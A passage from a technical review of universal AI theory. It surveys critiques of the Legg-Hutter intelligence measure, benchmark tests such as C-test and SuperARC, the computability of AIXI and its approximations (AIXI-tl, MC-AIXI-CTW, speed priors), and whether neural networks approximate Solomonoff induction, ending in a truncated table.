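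This leaves a separate scale for each reference machine. On each scale, the scores are well defined and the AIXI built for that machine ranks first. Legg and Hutter had already admitted in 2007 that changing the machine could change the order of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple, and suggested limiting its number of states and symbols. Nobody has proved that the effect would be minor under these conditions, but it must be for anyone to speak of *the* Legg-Hutter score.

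### Rewards and irrelevant worlds

Only reward counts towards the score. Legg and Hutter chose it because an agent needs some way to learn its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would rule out even dogs and cats. A reward signal works for any goal, much as a trainer can use treats to teach a dog many tricks.

The drawback is that an able agent that wants something other than reward gets a low score. An agent that uses all of AIXI's ability to *minimize* reward gets the lowest score, although Leike and Hutter point out that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high. So a low score can mean that an agent is incompetent or that it has other aims. This matters little for a machine built to seek reward, but it makes the score a doubtful measure of intelligence in people and animals.

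Another complaint is that most computable worlds are unrelated to anything people care about. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the full set too broad could restrict it to tasks of current and future human interest. A hard restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so they also mention a soft one, which gives relevant tasks more probability. This amounts to picking a reference machine on which those tasks have short programs, and someone has to decide which tasks are relevant. They use the score to give formal grounding to the idea of a continuum of intelligence, and stress that they don't use it literally.

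*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) goes further and replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. This measure is practical but no longer universal, because the result depends on who writes the list.

Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method. A trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data. A specialised algorithm may still beat AIXI on a particular benchmark, but not on a broad enough set of tasks.

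### A critique from decision theory

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but they object to weighting those environments by simplicity. They argue that "simplicity" is vague and that they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real.

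They also point out that averaging over a prior is only one reasonable way to decide under uncertainty. Two other rules need no weights. The *maximin* rule is to choose the option whose worst result is best. The *minimax-regret* rule is to compare each option with the best one in each environment and choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

Both rules rank agent X above Y in the example above, although Y scored higher on the first machine. X's worst result is 0.5, while Y's is 0. X trails the better agent by at most 0.2, while Y trails by 1 in the second environment.

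Neither rule can rank agents over all computable environments, so both are useful only after someone restricts the set of environments. Some environments never give any reward, so every agent's worst result is 0. And for every deterministic agent, there is an environment that gives no reward if the first action is the one that agent chooses and full reward otherwise, so every such agent has the maximum regret of 1.

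For Dominitz and Manski, drawing up that list is the part that takes intelligence. A decision maker should neither assume more than the evidence supports nor ignore credible information. Their main example is missing data. Suppose that 67% of households answer a survey, roughly the response rate of the US government's main household survey in July 2025, and that 60% of those say yes to some question. The true share could be anywhere from 40% to 73%, depending on how the other households would have answered. A larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow this range. Assuming that the missing households resemble the rest gives exactly 60%, but being the simplest assumption doesn't make it credible.

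This is a good argument against treating the universal prior as a description of what is likely to be true, but a weaker one against having weights at all, because a sum over infinitely many environments can't use equal weights. Dominitz and Manski also concede that words like "credible" and "realistic" don't remove the vagueness.

### Skill or the speed of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its initial knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the generalisation. He argues that performance doesn't measure intelligence, because skill is only the output of intelligence, and enough built-in knowledge or practice can produce great skill with almost no ability to generalise. By his definition, if two programs play a new game equally well,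 one after ten practice games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent.

The Legg-Hutter score partly accounts for this. Slow learners score lower because they miss rewards while learning. But the score doesn't correct for built-in knowledge. The table of AIXI's first 44 actions would get a nearly maximal score without learning anything, and Chollet would consider it a nearly perfect example of skill without intelligence.

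Legg and Hutter deliberately left computational efficiency out of their measure. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, we wouldn't call it *more* intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller.

One limit of Chollet's definition is that it ties general AI to human tasks and human starting knowledge, which Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid. He applied the definition in the ARC-AGI benchmarks, whose puzzles are easy for people but hard to solve by memorisation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that.

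### From a formula to a test

Nobody can compute the Legg-Hutter score exactly, because it contains $K$. Legg and Hutter suggested generating environments from random programs, testing an agent in each and weighting the results. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but cautioned that building a practical test was "not straightforward".

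In 1998, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado had already published a usable test for prediction alone, the C-test. Test-takers give the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). The test measures difficulty by Levin's $Kt$, a computable quantity that adds the length of a program to the logarithm of its running time. It includes a sequence only if no rival rule of similar length continues it differently. It excludes a, b, b, c, c, because "the $n$th letter $n$ times" gives c next and "one a, then every letter twice" gives d.

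*SuperARC* (2026), by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, uses similar ideas to test claims of AGI and superintelligence. Systems have to find and extend the patterns in sequences of increasing algorithmic complexity. Most of the sequences are binary, so that human knowledge gives no advantage. The leading language models beat most other systems on several tasks but remained far from the ideal performance defined by the theory, and newer versions often did worse than older ones. A hybrid of neural networks and symbolic methods did better than specialised prediction models on a simplified example.

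Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, reports that language models asked for the pattern behind a sequence in *SuperARC* mostly answered with the equivalent of "print the sequence". He doesn't find this surprising. He argues that the test uses a fixed stock of sequences and doesn't exclude rival continuations, and that its use of binary strings removes the shared knowledge that would make a short description possible. He has a competing test to promote, but the criticism seems fair. For a short string, a program that lists the symbols may well be the shortest one, as in the toy machine where copying outweighed the pattern at first.

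*SuperARC* argues that AI can progress further only in combination with symbolic methods, because prediction depends on algorithmic compression. This doesn't follow, since a theorem about what good prediction requires doesn't show which kinds of system can achieve it. The journal accepted the paper in May 2026, so its results don't cover models released since then.

Hernández-Orallo's new test, C-test ONE, uses a small language model as the reference machine. Programs are English prompts, which count for more bits the less probable they are under the model. For example, a hint with a probability of 1 in 1,024 counts for 10 bits, and if the model then needs 1,024 tokens to reach the answer, that adds another 10. Each question starts from a known rule, such as the first letters of the chemical elements in order, so a weak model can create and check questions that much stronger models can't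 solve.

Of 151 candidate questions, 51 passed every filter when the reference machine was Qwen3-14B. Twelve models took the test, and their success fell as the calculated difficulty rose (rank correlation −0.79). Leaving out running time barely changed the correlation (−0.78), so most of the predictive power comes from the hint's size in bits. On the fitted curve, the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, drops below one correct answer in three at about 190 bits, while the hardest question is rated at 380. The few questions in that upper range are all sequences with a bias towards Western culture. The choice of reference machine also matters, since only 32 questions passed with the smaller Qwen3-8B, and many of the same items were rated as harder.

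## The cost of computation: what can be approximated

Nobody can run AIXI or compute the score that ranks it first. Genewein and colleagues call this the "big crux" of the theory. A computer can approximate some uncomputable things ever more closely by running for longer, but for others extra running time doesn't help. AIXI is close to the boundary between these two kinds, and small changes to its definition can move it from one to the other.

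### Degrees of uncomputability

Mathematicians sort uncomputable problems into levels, called the *arithmetical hierarchy*. A program halts if there exists a step at which it stops, so a computer can confirm that a program halts by running it and waiting. It is harder to determine whether a program halts on every input, because such a step must exist for every input, and no amount of waiting can confirm either answer. Further alternations of "for every" and "there exists" lead to higher levels. A machine could solve the problems at one level if it could look up the answers to halting questions from the level below.

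A problem is *limit computable* if some program keeps giving answers, may revise them, and eventually settles on the right one. The halting problem is limit computable because a program can simulate the machine, answering "no" until it halts and "yes" afterwards. Anyone who sees a "no" can't tell whether it will last. No ordinary computer can approximate anything beyond this level. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that an ideal agent has to be limit computable, because otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research.

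Exact AIXI has trouble meeting this standard, partly because of ties. AIXI compares the values of its actions, but a computer can only estimate those values. If two actions are worth exactly the same, the action with the higher estimate may keep changing forever, and the agent's choice changes with it. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best can avoid this by changing its choice only when another action's estimate is clearly higher.

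An infinite horizon causes a different problem, because some environments stop producing output. Hutter's original definition counted only the rewards in futures that continue forever, and no computer can check that a future never ends. The definition also leads to strange choices, such as preferring a reward of 0.01 followed by an eternity of zeros to a reward of 1 after which the environment ends. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, even if the environment later ends.

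| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal | Within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | At most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |
| Infinite horizon, original definition | At most two levels above | At most one level above |
| Infinite horizon, revised definition | At most one level above | Limit computable |

These are upper limits. Leike and Hutter prove that the original infinite-horizon version can fail to be limit computable, even with a margin of $\varepsilon$, but their proof uses a specially built reference machine.

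For every reference machine, they prove only that AIXI isn't computable. Suppose it were. Then a computable environment could simulate AIXI, give no reward while the agent does what AIXI would do, and give the maximum reward forever once the agent departs from this. AIXI assigns this environment some prior weight $w$. In this environment, AIXI learns to predict its own rewards, so the total reward it expects eventually falls below $w$ (on a scale where the maximum forever is worth 1). But departing would be worth at least $w$, because the evidence never lowers this environment's weight. AIXI would therefore depart, which contradicts the assumption that the environment simulates it correctly.

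Settling for $\varepsilon$ sacrifices little, since the margin can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate. In a companion paper, Leike and Hutter also describe a limit-computable agent based on BayesExp. Unlike AIXI, this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal. The main drawback of limit computability is that there is no way to tell when an answer is final. For example, a computer could fill in a table of nearly optimal first actions and eventually stop revising it, but nobody could tell that the last revision had happened.

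### AIXI-tl

Hutter's computable substitute, AIXI-tl, considers only programs that are at most $l$ bits long and take at most $t$ steps per round. Hutter rejected the more obvious design, which keeps AIXI's equation but leaves out environments whose programs are too long or too slow, because the agent would still plan by working through every possible future. In chess, such an agent would be guaranteed to match only players that also search by brute force within the time limit, and those play very poorly.

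AIXI-tl instead searches through policies. In every round, each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect, and the agent follows the program with the highest estimate. To keep bad programs from being chosen for inflated estimates, AIXI-tl considers only programs that are proven never to overestimate their expected reward under the universal prior, though they may underestimate it. The procedure, slightly condensed, is as follows.

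1. Write out every string of a chosen length $P$, and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overstates its reward.
2. Discard the programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. Run all the remaining programs on the history so far. If a program hasn't answered after $t$ steps, set its claim to zero.
4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest claim.
5. Add the resulting observation and reward to the history, and return to step 3.

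Such proofs can exist even though the true expected reward is uncomputable, because a computer can approximate it from below. (Hutter leaves out a scaling factor that is the same for every candidate.) A program can run the approximation for a while and output the total so far as its estimate, which is never too high. With more time, the estimate can get closer to the true value.

Hutter's theorem says that AIXI-tl's claimed reward is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits whose claim has a short enough proof. This guarantee is limited because it ranks programs by provable reward. A brilliant chess program with no provable estimate of its own reward might have to claim zero, and AIXI-tl would then choose a mediocre program with a provable claim above zero. Hutter acknowledges the problem, though he doubts that very capable programs choose good actions without some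 justification. Control can also pass from one program to another in the middle of a plan, leaving the second to continue from a situation the first created.

Choosing each action takes computation time of order $t\cdot2^l$. If $l$ is 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, there are roughly $10^{30}$ programs to run. A computer that ran $10^{18}$ of them per second would take 40,000 years to choose one action. Before its first action, the agent also has to check $2^P$ possible proofs, and $P$ is normally much larger than $l$. If $P$ is 1000, there are about $10^{301}$ of them. Hutter expected that removing the factor $2^l$ without losing universality would be very difficult. He found a related algorithm that avoids the factor, but its fixed computation time is even larger.

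### MC-AIXI-CTW, a version that ran

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) introduced the first AIXI approximation that a workstation could run. Its agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the two computationally demanding parts of the equation, prediction and planning, with methods that need less computation.

For prediction it uses *context-tree weighting*, which considers only rules that predict the next bit from at most the last $D$ bits. Each rule is a tree. It looks at the latest bit, then perhaps the one before, and so on until it reaches a leaf, which counts the 0s and 1s that have followed that pattern. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the predicted probability of a 1 is

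$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1},$$

so one zero and three ones give 0.7. A tree with more branches takes more bits to describe, and each extra bit halves its starting weight, as in the universal prior.

There are 26 such trees for $D=3$ and 458,330 for $D=5$, and each further bit roughly squares the number. The experiments used values of $D$ from 32 to 96. Context-tree weighting can still calculate the exact weighted average over all the trees, because they share branches and a new bit affects only the nodes that match the most recent bits. The time per bit is proportional to $D$, while averaging over the trees one by one would take time of order $2^{2^D}$.

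Planning uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which samples possible futures. In tic-tac-toe, with nine actions and 19,683 possible observations, nine rounds of full planning would cover about $10^{47}$ sequences. The search plays out a few hundred or a few thousand imagined games using the learned model. After a history $h$, it tries the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\hat V(ha)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

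Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average total reward from earlier simulations that took this action, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $T$ counts visits. The square-root term is larger for actions the search has rarely tried, and the constant $C$ sets its weight. When a simulation reaches a position the search hasn't seen, it continues with random actions up to the horizon and then updates the averages along its path. As the number of simulations grows without limit, the estimates converge to the values full planning would give.

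Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small games without telling it the rules. It learned by playing, at first almost entirely at random, and then played 5,000 rounds without exploring. The table shows how much experience and search time it needed to play optimally or nearly optimally. The last column gives the results of a simpler planner that uses the same model and the same number of simulations but doesn't build a tree.

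| Game | Rounds of experience | Seconds per action | Reward per round | Simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
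| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In the tiger game, one door hides gold and the other a tiger. The agent loses 100 points for opening the wrong door and 1 point for listening, which gives the right answer 85% of the time. In the extended version, the agent can listen usefully only while sitting and has to stand up before it opens a door. Doing well requires planning several steps ahead, and the simpler planner loses points overall. In most of the other games, tree search added little, and learning an accurate model mattered more. MC-AIXI-CTW did at least as well as two rival general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every game. But it needed five million rounds to master Kuhn poker, even though the game uses only three cards.

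The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ states. The agent could see the walls next to it and any ghosts or food in a straight line, and could smell food nearby, but it had no map. It gained 10 points for each pellet and 100 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. Its results improved with more experience and with more simulations per move.

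This was an achievement for a program that started without knowing the rules, but the agent only partly approximates AIXI. Suppose an environment gives a reward in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. A program of a few lines can describe this pattern, but the gaps soon exceed any fixed memory of $D$ bits, so no tree can represent it. More computing power brings the agent closer to the best Bayesian agent for its class of trees, and that class is much smaller than the class of all computable environments. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. It also has to explore at random, because its planning horizon, only four rounds in Pac-Man, is too short for it to value information the way AIXI does.

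Later work in this line widened the class of models. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, replaced the last $D$ bits with yes-or-no features of the whole history, such as whether infections have risen over the past ten rounds. These features are written in a formal logic. The agent selects a useful subset and applies a generalised form of context-tree weighting to it. The paper tests the agent on controlling epidemics in large contact networks. This method removes the fixed memory limit, but someone has to supply a language in which the important features are easy to express. Other approximations use learned neural predictors.

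### Penalising slow programs

Another way to make the theory computable is to change the prior. The universal prior ignores running time, which is why no computer can finish evaluating it. In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a *speed prior*, which gives slow programs less weight. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) describes it as a monkey that has to type out a time limit before it types a program. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a simpler variant,

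$$S(x)=\sum_{p\text{ prints }x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)},$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to print $x$. Doubling the running time therefore costs as much as adding one bit. Suppose a 100-bit program needs a million steps and a 105-bit program needs a thousand. The universal prior gives the shorter program 32 times the weight of the longer one, and the speed prior roughly reverses that ratio.

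The speed prior $S$ has a weaker error bound than Solomonoff's $M$. If a program $p$ prints the sequence $x$, $S(x)$ is at least that program's contribution, so the total log loss is at most $\ell(p)+\log_2 t(p,x)$ bits. For a 100-bit program that takes $n^2$ steps to print $n$ symbols, the limit after a million symbols is about 140 bits, compared with 100 for $M$. The difference is small, although it grows with the logarithm of $n$. But if the program needs $2^n$ steps, the limit grows by one bit per symbol and guarantees nothing. The speed prior's guarantees therefore cover only data that an efficient program can produce or whose probabilities it can estimate. For Schmidhuber's original version, Filan and colleagues prove a bound only for sequences without randomness, and they suspect that it fails for random ones.

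The penalty can also favour the wrong explanation. If the true explanation is a simulation of physics that takes $10^{120}$ steps, it loses about 399 bits of weight. A fast rule of thumb can then outweigh it, even if the rule is hundreds of bits longer, until the rule makes enough mistakes.

Speed priors are computable, but slow to compute. The known methods take exponential time in the length of the data for Schmidhuber's version and doubly exponential time for the variant. Filan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can approximate either one closely in polynomial time. The proof adapts Putnam's trick by replacing "computable" with "efficiently computable". A polynomial-time predictor would be wrong every time on some efficiently generated sequence, but the bound allows only a logarithmic number of errors there. Fixing the time limit for the sources in advance gives a polynomial-time predictor,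 but one with no guarantee for sources that exceed the limit.

Cryptography gives another reason to doubt that a fast universal predictor exists. Modern encryption relies on *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. With such a function, a short, fast program can stretch a secret key into a long stream of bits that no efficient method can distinguish from coin tosses. A fast predictor that could learn to predict the output of every fast program would predict this stream too, and so break the encryption. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, survey a result in the other direction. Time-bounded Solomonoff induction would run in polynomial time if a time-bounded form of Kolmogorov complexity could be estimated efficiently, but that assumption rules out a type of one-way function. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) uses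 approximate samples from a time-bounded version of the universal distribution instead of calculating the universal probabilities. Goldberg and colleagues point out that efficient algorithms are more likely to exist for narrower learning tasks than for learning everything at once.

### What more computing power buys

Ebtekar and colleagues consider the parallel search that approximates $M$ from below and gives each $n$-bit program a share $2^{-n}$ of the computing time. This search can compete with any predictor that is both short and fast, but the extra running time grows exponentially with the length of that predictor's program. A 30-bit program gets about a billionth of the computing time. Doubling the computing power allows programs one bit longer, and a thousandfold increase adds ten bits, little more than one character of text. AIXI-tl's computing time also doubles with each extra bit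 of program length.

Waiting for the predictions to settle for good is far worse, because it can take as long as the slowest program that ever halts. The longest-running five-state Turing machine that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. Researchers know of a six-state machine that, before halting, runs for more steps than an exponential tower of twos whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. These waiting times grow faster than any computable function.

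More computing power improves these approximations, but each increase helps blind search very little. MC-AIXI-CTW worked mainly because the models in its class share enough structure to be averaged over with little computation. Methods that try every program need computation that grows exponentially with program length. A method can avoid this growth by finding a good million-bit program without first trying the shorter ones, as neural network training seems to do, but it then loses the guarantee that comes from having tried them all.

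## Do large neural networks approximate universal AI?

The argument that neural network training leads towards universal AI has two premises. One is that a large network trained to minimize log loss on varied data approximates Solomonoff induction. The other is that a good enough predictor can choose actions with little separate planning. Theorems support both premises, but real systems only partly meet the theorems' conditions.

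### How a network with fixed weights can learn

Suppose half the coins in a large bag land heads nine times in ten, and the other half only one time in ten. Someone repeatedly draws a coin, tosses it many times, and trains a network to predict each toss from the earlier ones. After a single head, the best prediction is 82% heads, because 82% of the training sequences that start with a head continue with another, and log loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the real frequency.

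Bayes' rule gives the same number. After one head, the coin is 90% likely to favour heads, so the probability of another head is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. A network that minimizes its loss must therefore give the Bayesian answer, even though nobody programmed the rule into it.

This holds for any mixture of tasks. Let $\xi$ be the mixture that generates the training sequences. The expected log loss of a predictor $\rho$ is then

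$$H(\xi)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\rho).$$

The first term is the unavoidable uncertainty in the data, which is the same for every predictor. The second is the extra loss from using $\rho$ in place of $\xi$, and it is zero only when the two agree. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new sequence through its internal activity as it reads. This is called *amortized* Bayesian prediction, because training does the heavy computation for inference in advance.

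*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests on data sources simple enough for an exact Bayesian solution. In one test, a coin's bias jumped at unannounced times. Over 256 symbols, the trained networks' total log loss differed from the exact algorithm's by only about 0.01 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits).

The theorem requires a network that can represent $\xi$ and a training method that finds the best weights. It also covers only new sequences from the same mixture.

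### Training on random programs

If the training tasks are random programs for a universal Turing machine, the mixture is Solomonoff's $M$. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried this with limits on program length and running time. They proved that the distribution of the training data converges to $M$ as the limits rise and the number of samples grows. An ideal network would therefore converge to $M$ too, but they call the assumptions about the network and its training "unrealistic".

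Their programs used a minimal language with seven instructions. Each ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed up to 256 symbols. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, using 500,000 batches of 128 sequences. Larger networks generally predicted better, and every network had a lower loss than a bound based on the program that had produced the sequence. This is an achievement, since the networks never saw the programs. But the bound is loose because it counts only one program, while $M$ sums over all programs with the same output, so beating the bound doesn't show how close a network is to $M$.

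Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks directly on data from the class of trees that context-tree weighting covers. The largest transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) matched the exact Bayesian predictor, as did the largest LSTM, an older design that carries a running memory from symbol to symbol. Transfer from random programs to other problems was weaker. Transformers trained only on random programs gained a little accuracy on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string.

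Most random programs print nothing interesting. The team proved that the sampling can favour more promising programs without losing universality, as long as every finite program keeps a nonzero probability and that probability shrinks to zero as programs get longer. Favouring these programs raised the yield of interesting ones by a factor of 137.

Rare programs remain a problem because training used only 64 million sequences. If the seven instructions were equally likely, a program starting with a particular series of 14 instructions would come up about once in 680 billion draws, so it would probably never appear in training. How the network handles such a program then depends on how it generalises, which the theorem about ideal training does not cover.

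Tests on longer sequences also showed that a network can match the Bayesian predictor within its training range but behave quite differently outside it. When the test sequences grew from 256 to 1,024 symbols, LSTMs coped fairly well but transformers often did worst. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) suggests that this may be because the transformers marked positions with fixed labels and had never seen a label above 256. A different labelling scheme might solve the problem, which exact context-tree weighting does not have.

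### Human data in place of random programs

Language models train on text and code that people wrote. Genewein and colleagues argue that such data are varied enough to serve as a heavily biased but approximately universal mixture. Their main evidence at this scale comes from compression. A predictor can compress data to roughly as many bits as its total log loss, so good compression means good prediction.

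Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained on text, compressed small images to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for the image format PNG, and speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. The model must have learned much of the files' structure as it read them. Transformers with at most 3.2 million parameters, also trained only on text, compressed text well but roughly doubled the size of the images.

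These figures leave out the size of the model. The test files came to one gigabyte, and with Chinchilla's weights included, the "compressed" version is about 140 times as large as the original. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images or audio, and on mixtures of these, to find a better balance between model size and compression. Some beat standard compressors even with their weights counted, but only on kinds of data they had trained on. The size of Chinchilla's weights is a serious objection to calling it a short program for those files, but a weaker objection to calling it a good general predictor, because the same weights can be used to compress any number of files.

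*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good compression, measured by low log loss, also doesn't show that a network weights programs by $2^{-\ell(p)}$. Any sufficiently general predictor should exploit statistical patterns, so passing a compression test is necessary for Solomonoff induction but far from sufficient. This seems right, and there is direct evidence that language models are not exact Bayesians. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian can't expect its own predictions to drift in a particular direction as more data arrive. Genewein and colleagues cite experiments in which leading language models systematically broke this rule, and attribute the violations to the gap between a real network and the ideal one.

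The theorem also doesn't cover tasks with zero weight in the training mixture, and no prompt can make an ideal Bayesian predictor give them weight. For tasks that are merely rare, Li and Teng give a bound that depends on the tasks' share of the training data. Suppose a network's log loss on its own mixture is within 0.01 bits of the ideal. For a family of tasks that makes up 0.1% of the mixture, the network's average squared error can exceed that of an ideal predictor for that family by at most about 28. If developers raise the share to 10% and the network still comes within 0.01 bits of the ideal, the bound falls to about 3. This is a reason to add synthetic examples of important but rare tasks.

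The same theorem shows how much the choice of reference machine can matter for an imperfect predictor. If the lengths of programs on two machines differ by up to 10 bits, switching from one machine's prior to the other's can multiply the effect of imperfect training by $4^{10}$, or about a million. Success on human data therefore guarantees little about computable data in general. No network could succeed on all computable data, because Putnam's trick works against every computable predictor. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the rival that beats the network needs only about as much running time as the network itself.

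### Pretraining as a search for short programs

A popular version of the claim comes from a conversation about training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X in April 2025. On a mathematics forum on 10 April, tomr (2025) linked to Altman's post and hoped that companies would start to treat AI as an approximation of Solomonoff induction and AIXI. The primary source is the OpenAI video *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, which *‘GPT-4.5’ directory* lists under Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect.

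*GPT 4.5*, a page of notes with extracts from the transcript, quotes a speaker who calls Solomonoff induction "the ideal intelligence" and describes pretraining as an attempt to find the shortest program that explains all the data humans have produced. The speaker offers this analogy as "one way to think about what pre-training is doing" and gives no theorem about what training finds.

The speaker's analogy also differs from the argument about amortized prediction, and either could be true without the other. The argument is about a trained network, which weighs many hypotheses about each new sequence, while the analogy is about training, which is supposed to look for a single short description of the whole training set.

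The closest theorem to the analogy is in Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*. It concerns *weight decay*, a standard technique that shrinks a network's weights slightly after every training step. Musat studies looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers as many times as they need and have a memory that keeps growing. Their weights have constant precision, so each is a multiple of some smallest step $\delta$. For a computable function $f$, the theorem is

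$$\min_{\theta\text{ computes }f}\frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p}\;\sim\;\frac{K(f)}{\log_2K(f)},$$

where $\|\theta\|_p^p$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power $p$. If every weight is either 0 or $\delta$, the left-hand side simply counts the nonzero weights. The symbol $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows.

The proof converts between networks and programs. A program can describe a network by listing its nonzero weights, and with $N$ of them it takes about $\log_2N$ bits to locate each one. A network with small weights therefore has a short program. Conversely, the choice of which weights are nonzero can store information at close to the same rate. Musat uses this to store any program in a network, along with a fixed circuit that runs it.

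The minimum norm does not equal $K$, despite the paper's title, because of the logarithm. Convergence is also slow. For a string with a complexity of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights, but Musat's construction uses about 375,000 to store a million bits.

The theorem connects weight decay to the universal prior. If the penalty on weights has the right strength, the best possible network compresses the data about as well as the single most probable hypothesis under that prior. Musat proves this only for the global optimum and does not show that training reaches it. No method could find the optimum for every function, since that would give a way to estimate $K$, which no algorithm can do reliably. Even at the optimum, the network represents one hypothesis, while Solomonoff induction averages over all of them.

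Musat's partial results suggest that random small weights do not produce something like the whole universal prior. As looped networks with independently drawn weights get wider, those with small norms become vanishingly rare if the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit. If that number stays finite, almost no network ever outputs anything.

Some experimental evidence suggests that ordinary networks trade simplicity against accuracy as a good compressor would. Suppose a complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a simple one but saves 0.2 bits on every label. The complex rule gives the shorter total description only after 5,000 examples. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) tested for such switches with images of handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit was below or above five. The digits' colour gave a simple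 but unreliable clue, their shape gave the real answer, and hidden watermarks gave a clue that a network could use only by memorising many patterns. As the training set grew, the networks changed which features they relied on in the same order as an optimal compressor. The images were partly artificial, so the result may not carry over to the much messier data used to train language models.

### Acting on predictions of one's own behaviour

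AIXI plans by working through every possible future. A chess player can avoid most of this work by predicting how the game would go if they made each possible move and then played as usual. If they always pick the move with the best predicted result, their usual play improves, and so do the results they predict for later moves. Two universal agents plan this way.

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, introduced Self-AIXI. It keeps a weighted mixture $\xi$ of environments, like AIXI, and a second mixture $\zeta$ of policies that might describe its own behaviour. It updates $\zeta$ by watching what it does. Write $h$ for the history and $Q_\nu^\pi(h,a)$ for the expected reward after action $a$ if the agent then follows policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest value of

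$$\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,Q_\nu^\pi(h,a),$$

where $\omega$ and $w$ are the current weights of the policies and environments. It maximizes over only one action, where AIXI maximizes over every future action as well.

Catt and colleagues announced a proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI and inherits its maximal Legg-Hutter score. Genewein and colleagues still present the convergence as a theorem in their 2026 review. But Kim and Lee, following an observation by Cole Wyeth, say the original proof makes unjustified assumptions. They repair the proof by having the agent sometimes act at random. Every short sequence of actions then has some chance of happening, so an agent whose predictions are accurate overall can't be badly wrong about the sequences it rarely tries. The modified agent comes within a margin of optimal that depends on how often it acts at random.

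Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment and predicts only its total reward over the next $H$ rounds. It can check a prediction only after those rounds have passed, so it rotates among at least $H$ predictors. If there are $N$ predictors, each learns from one completed total every $N$ rounds. With a discount of 0.9 per round and a target within 0.1 of the best possible value, the theorem's conditions allow $H=66$ and $N=104$. The agent can then choose at random in at most one round in a thousand, and it must distinguish at least 1,000 levels of reward.

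| Agent | What it predicts | How it picks an action | Long-run guarantee | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
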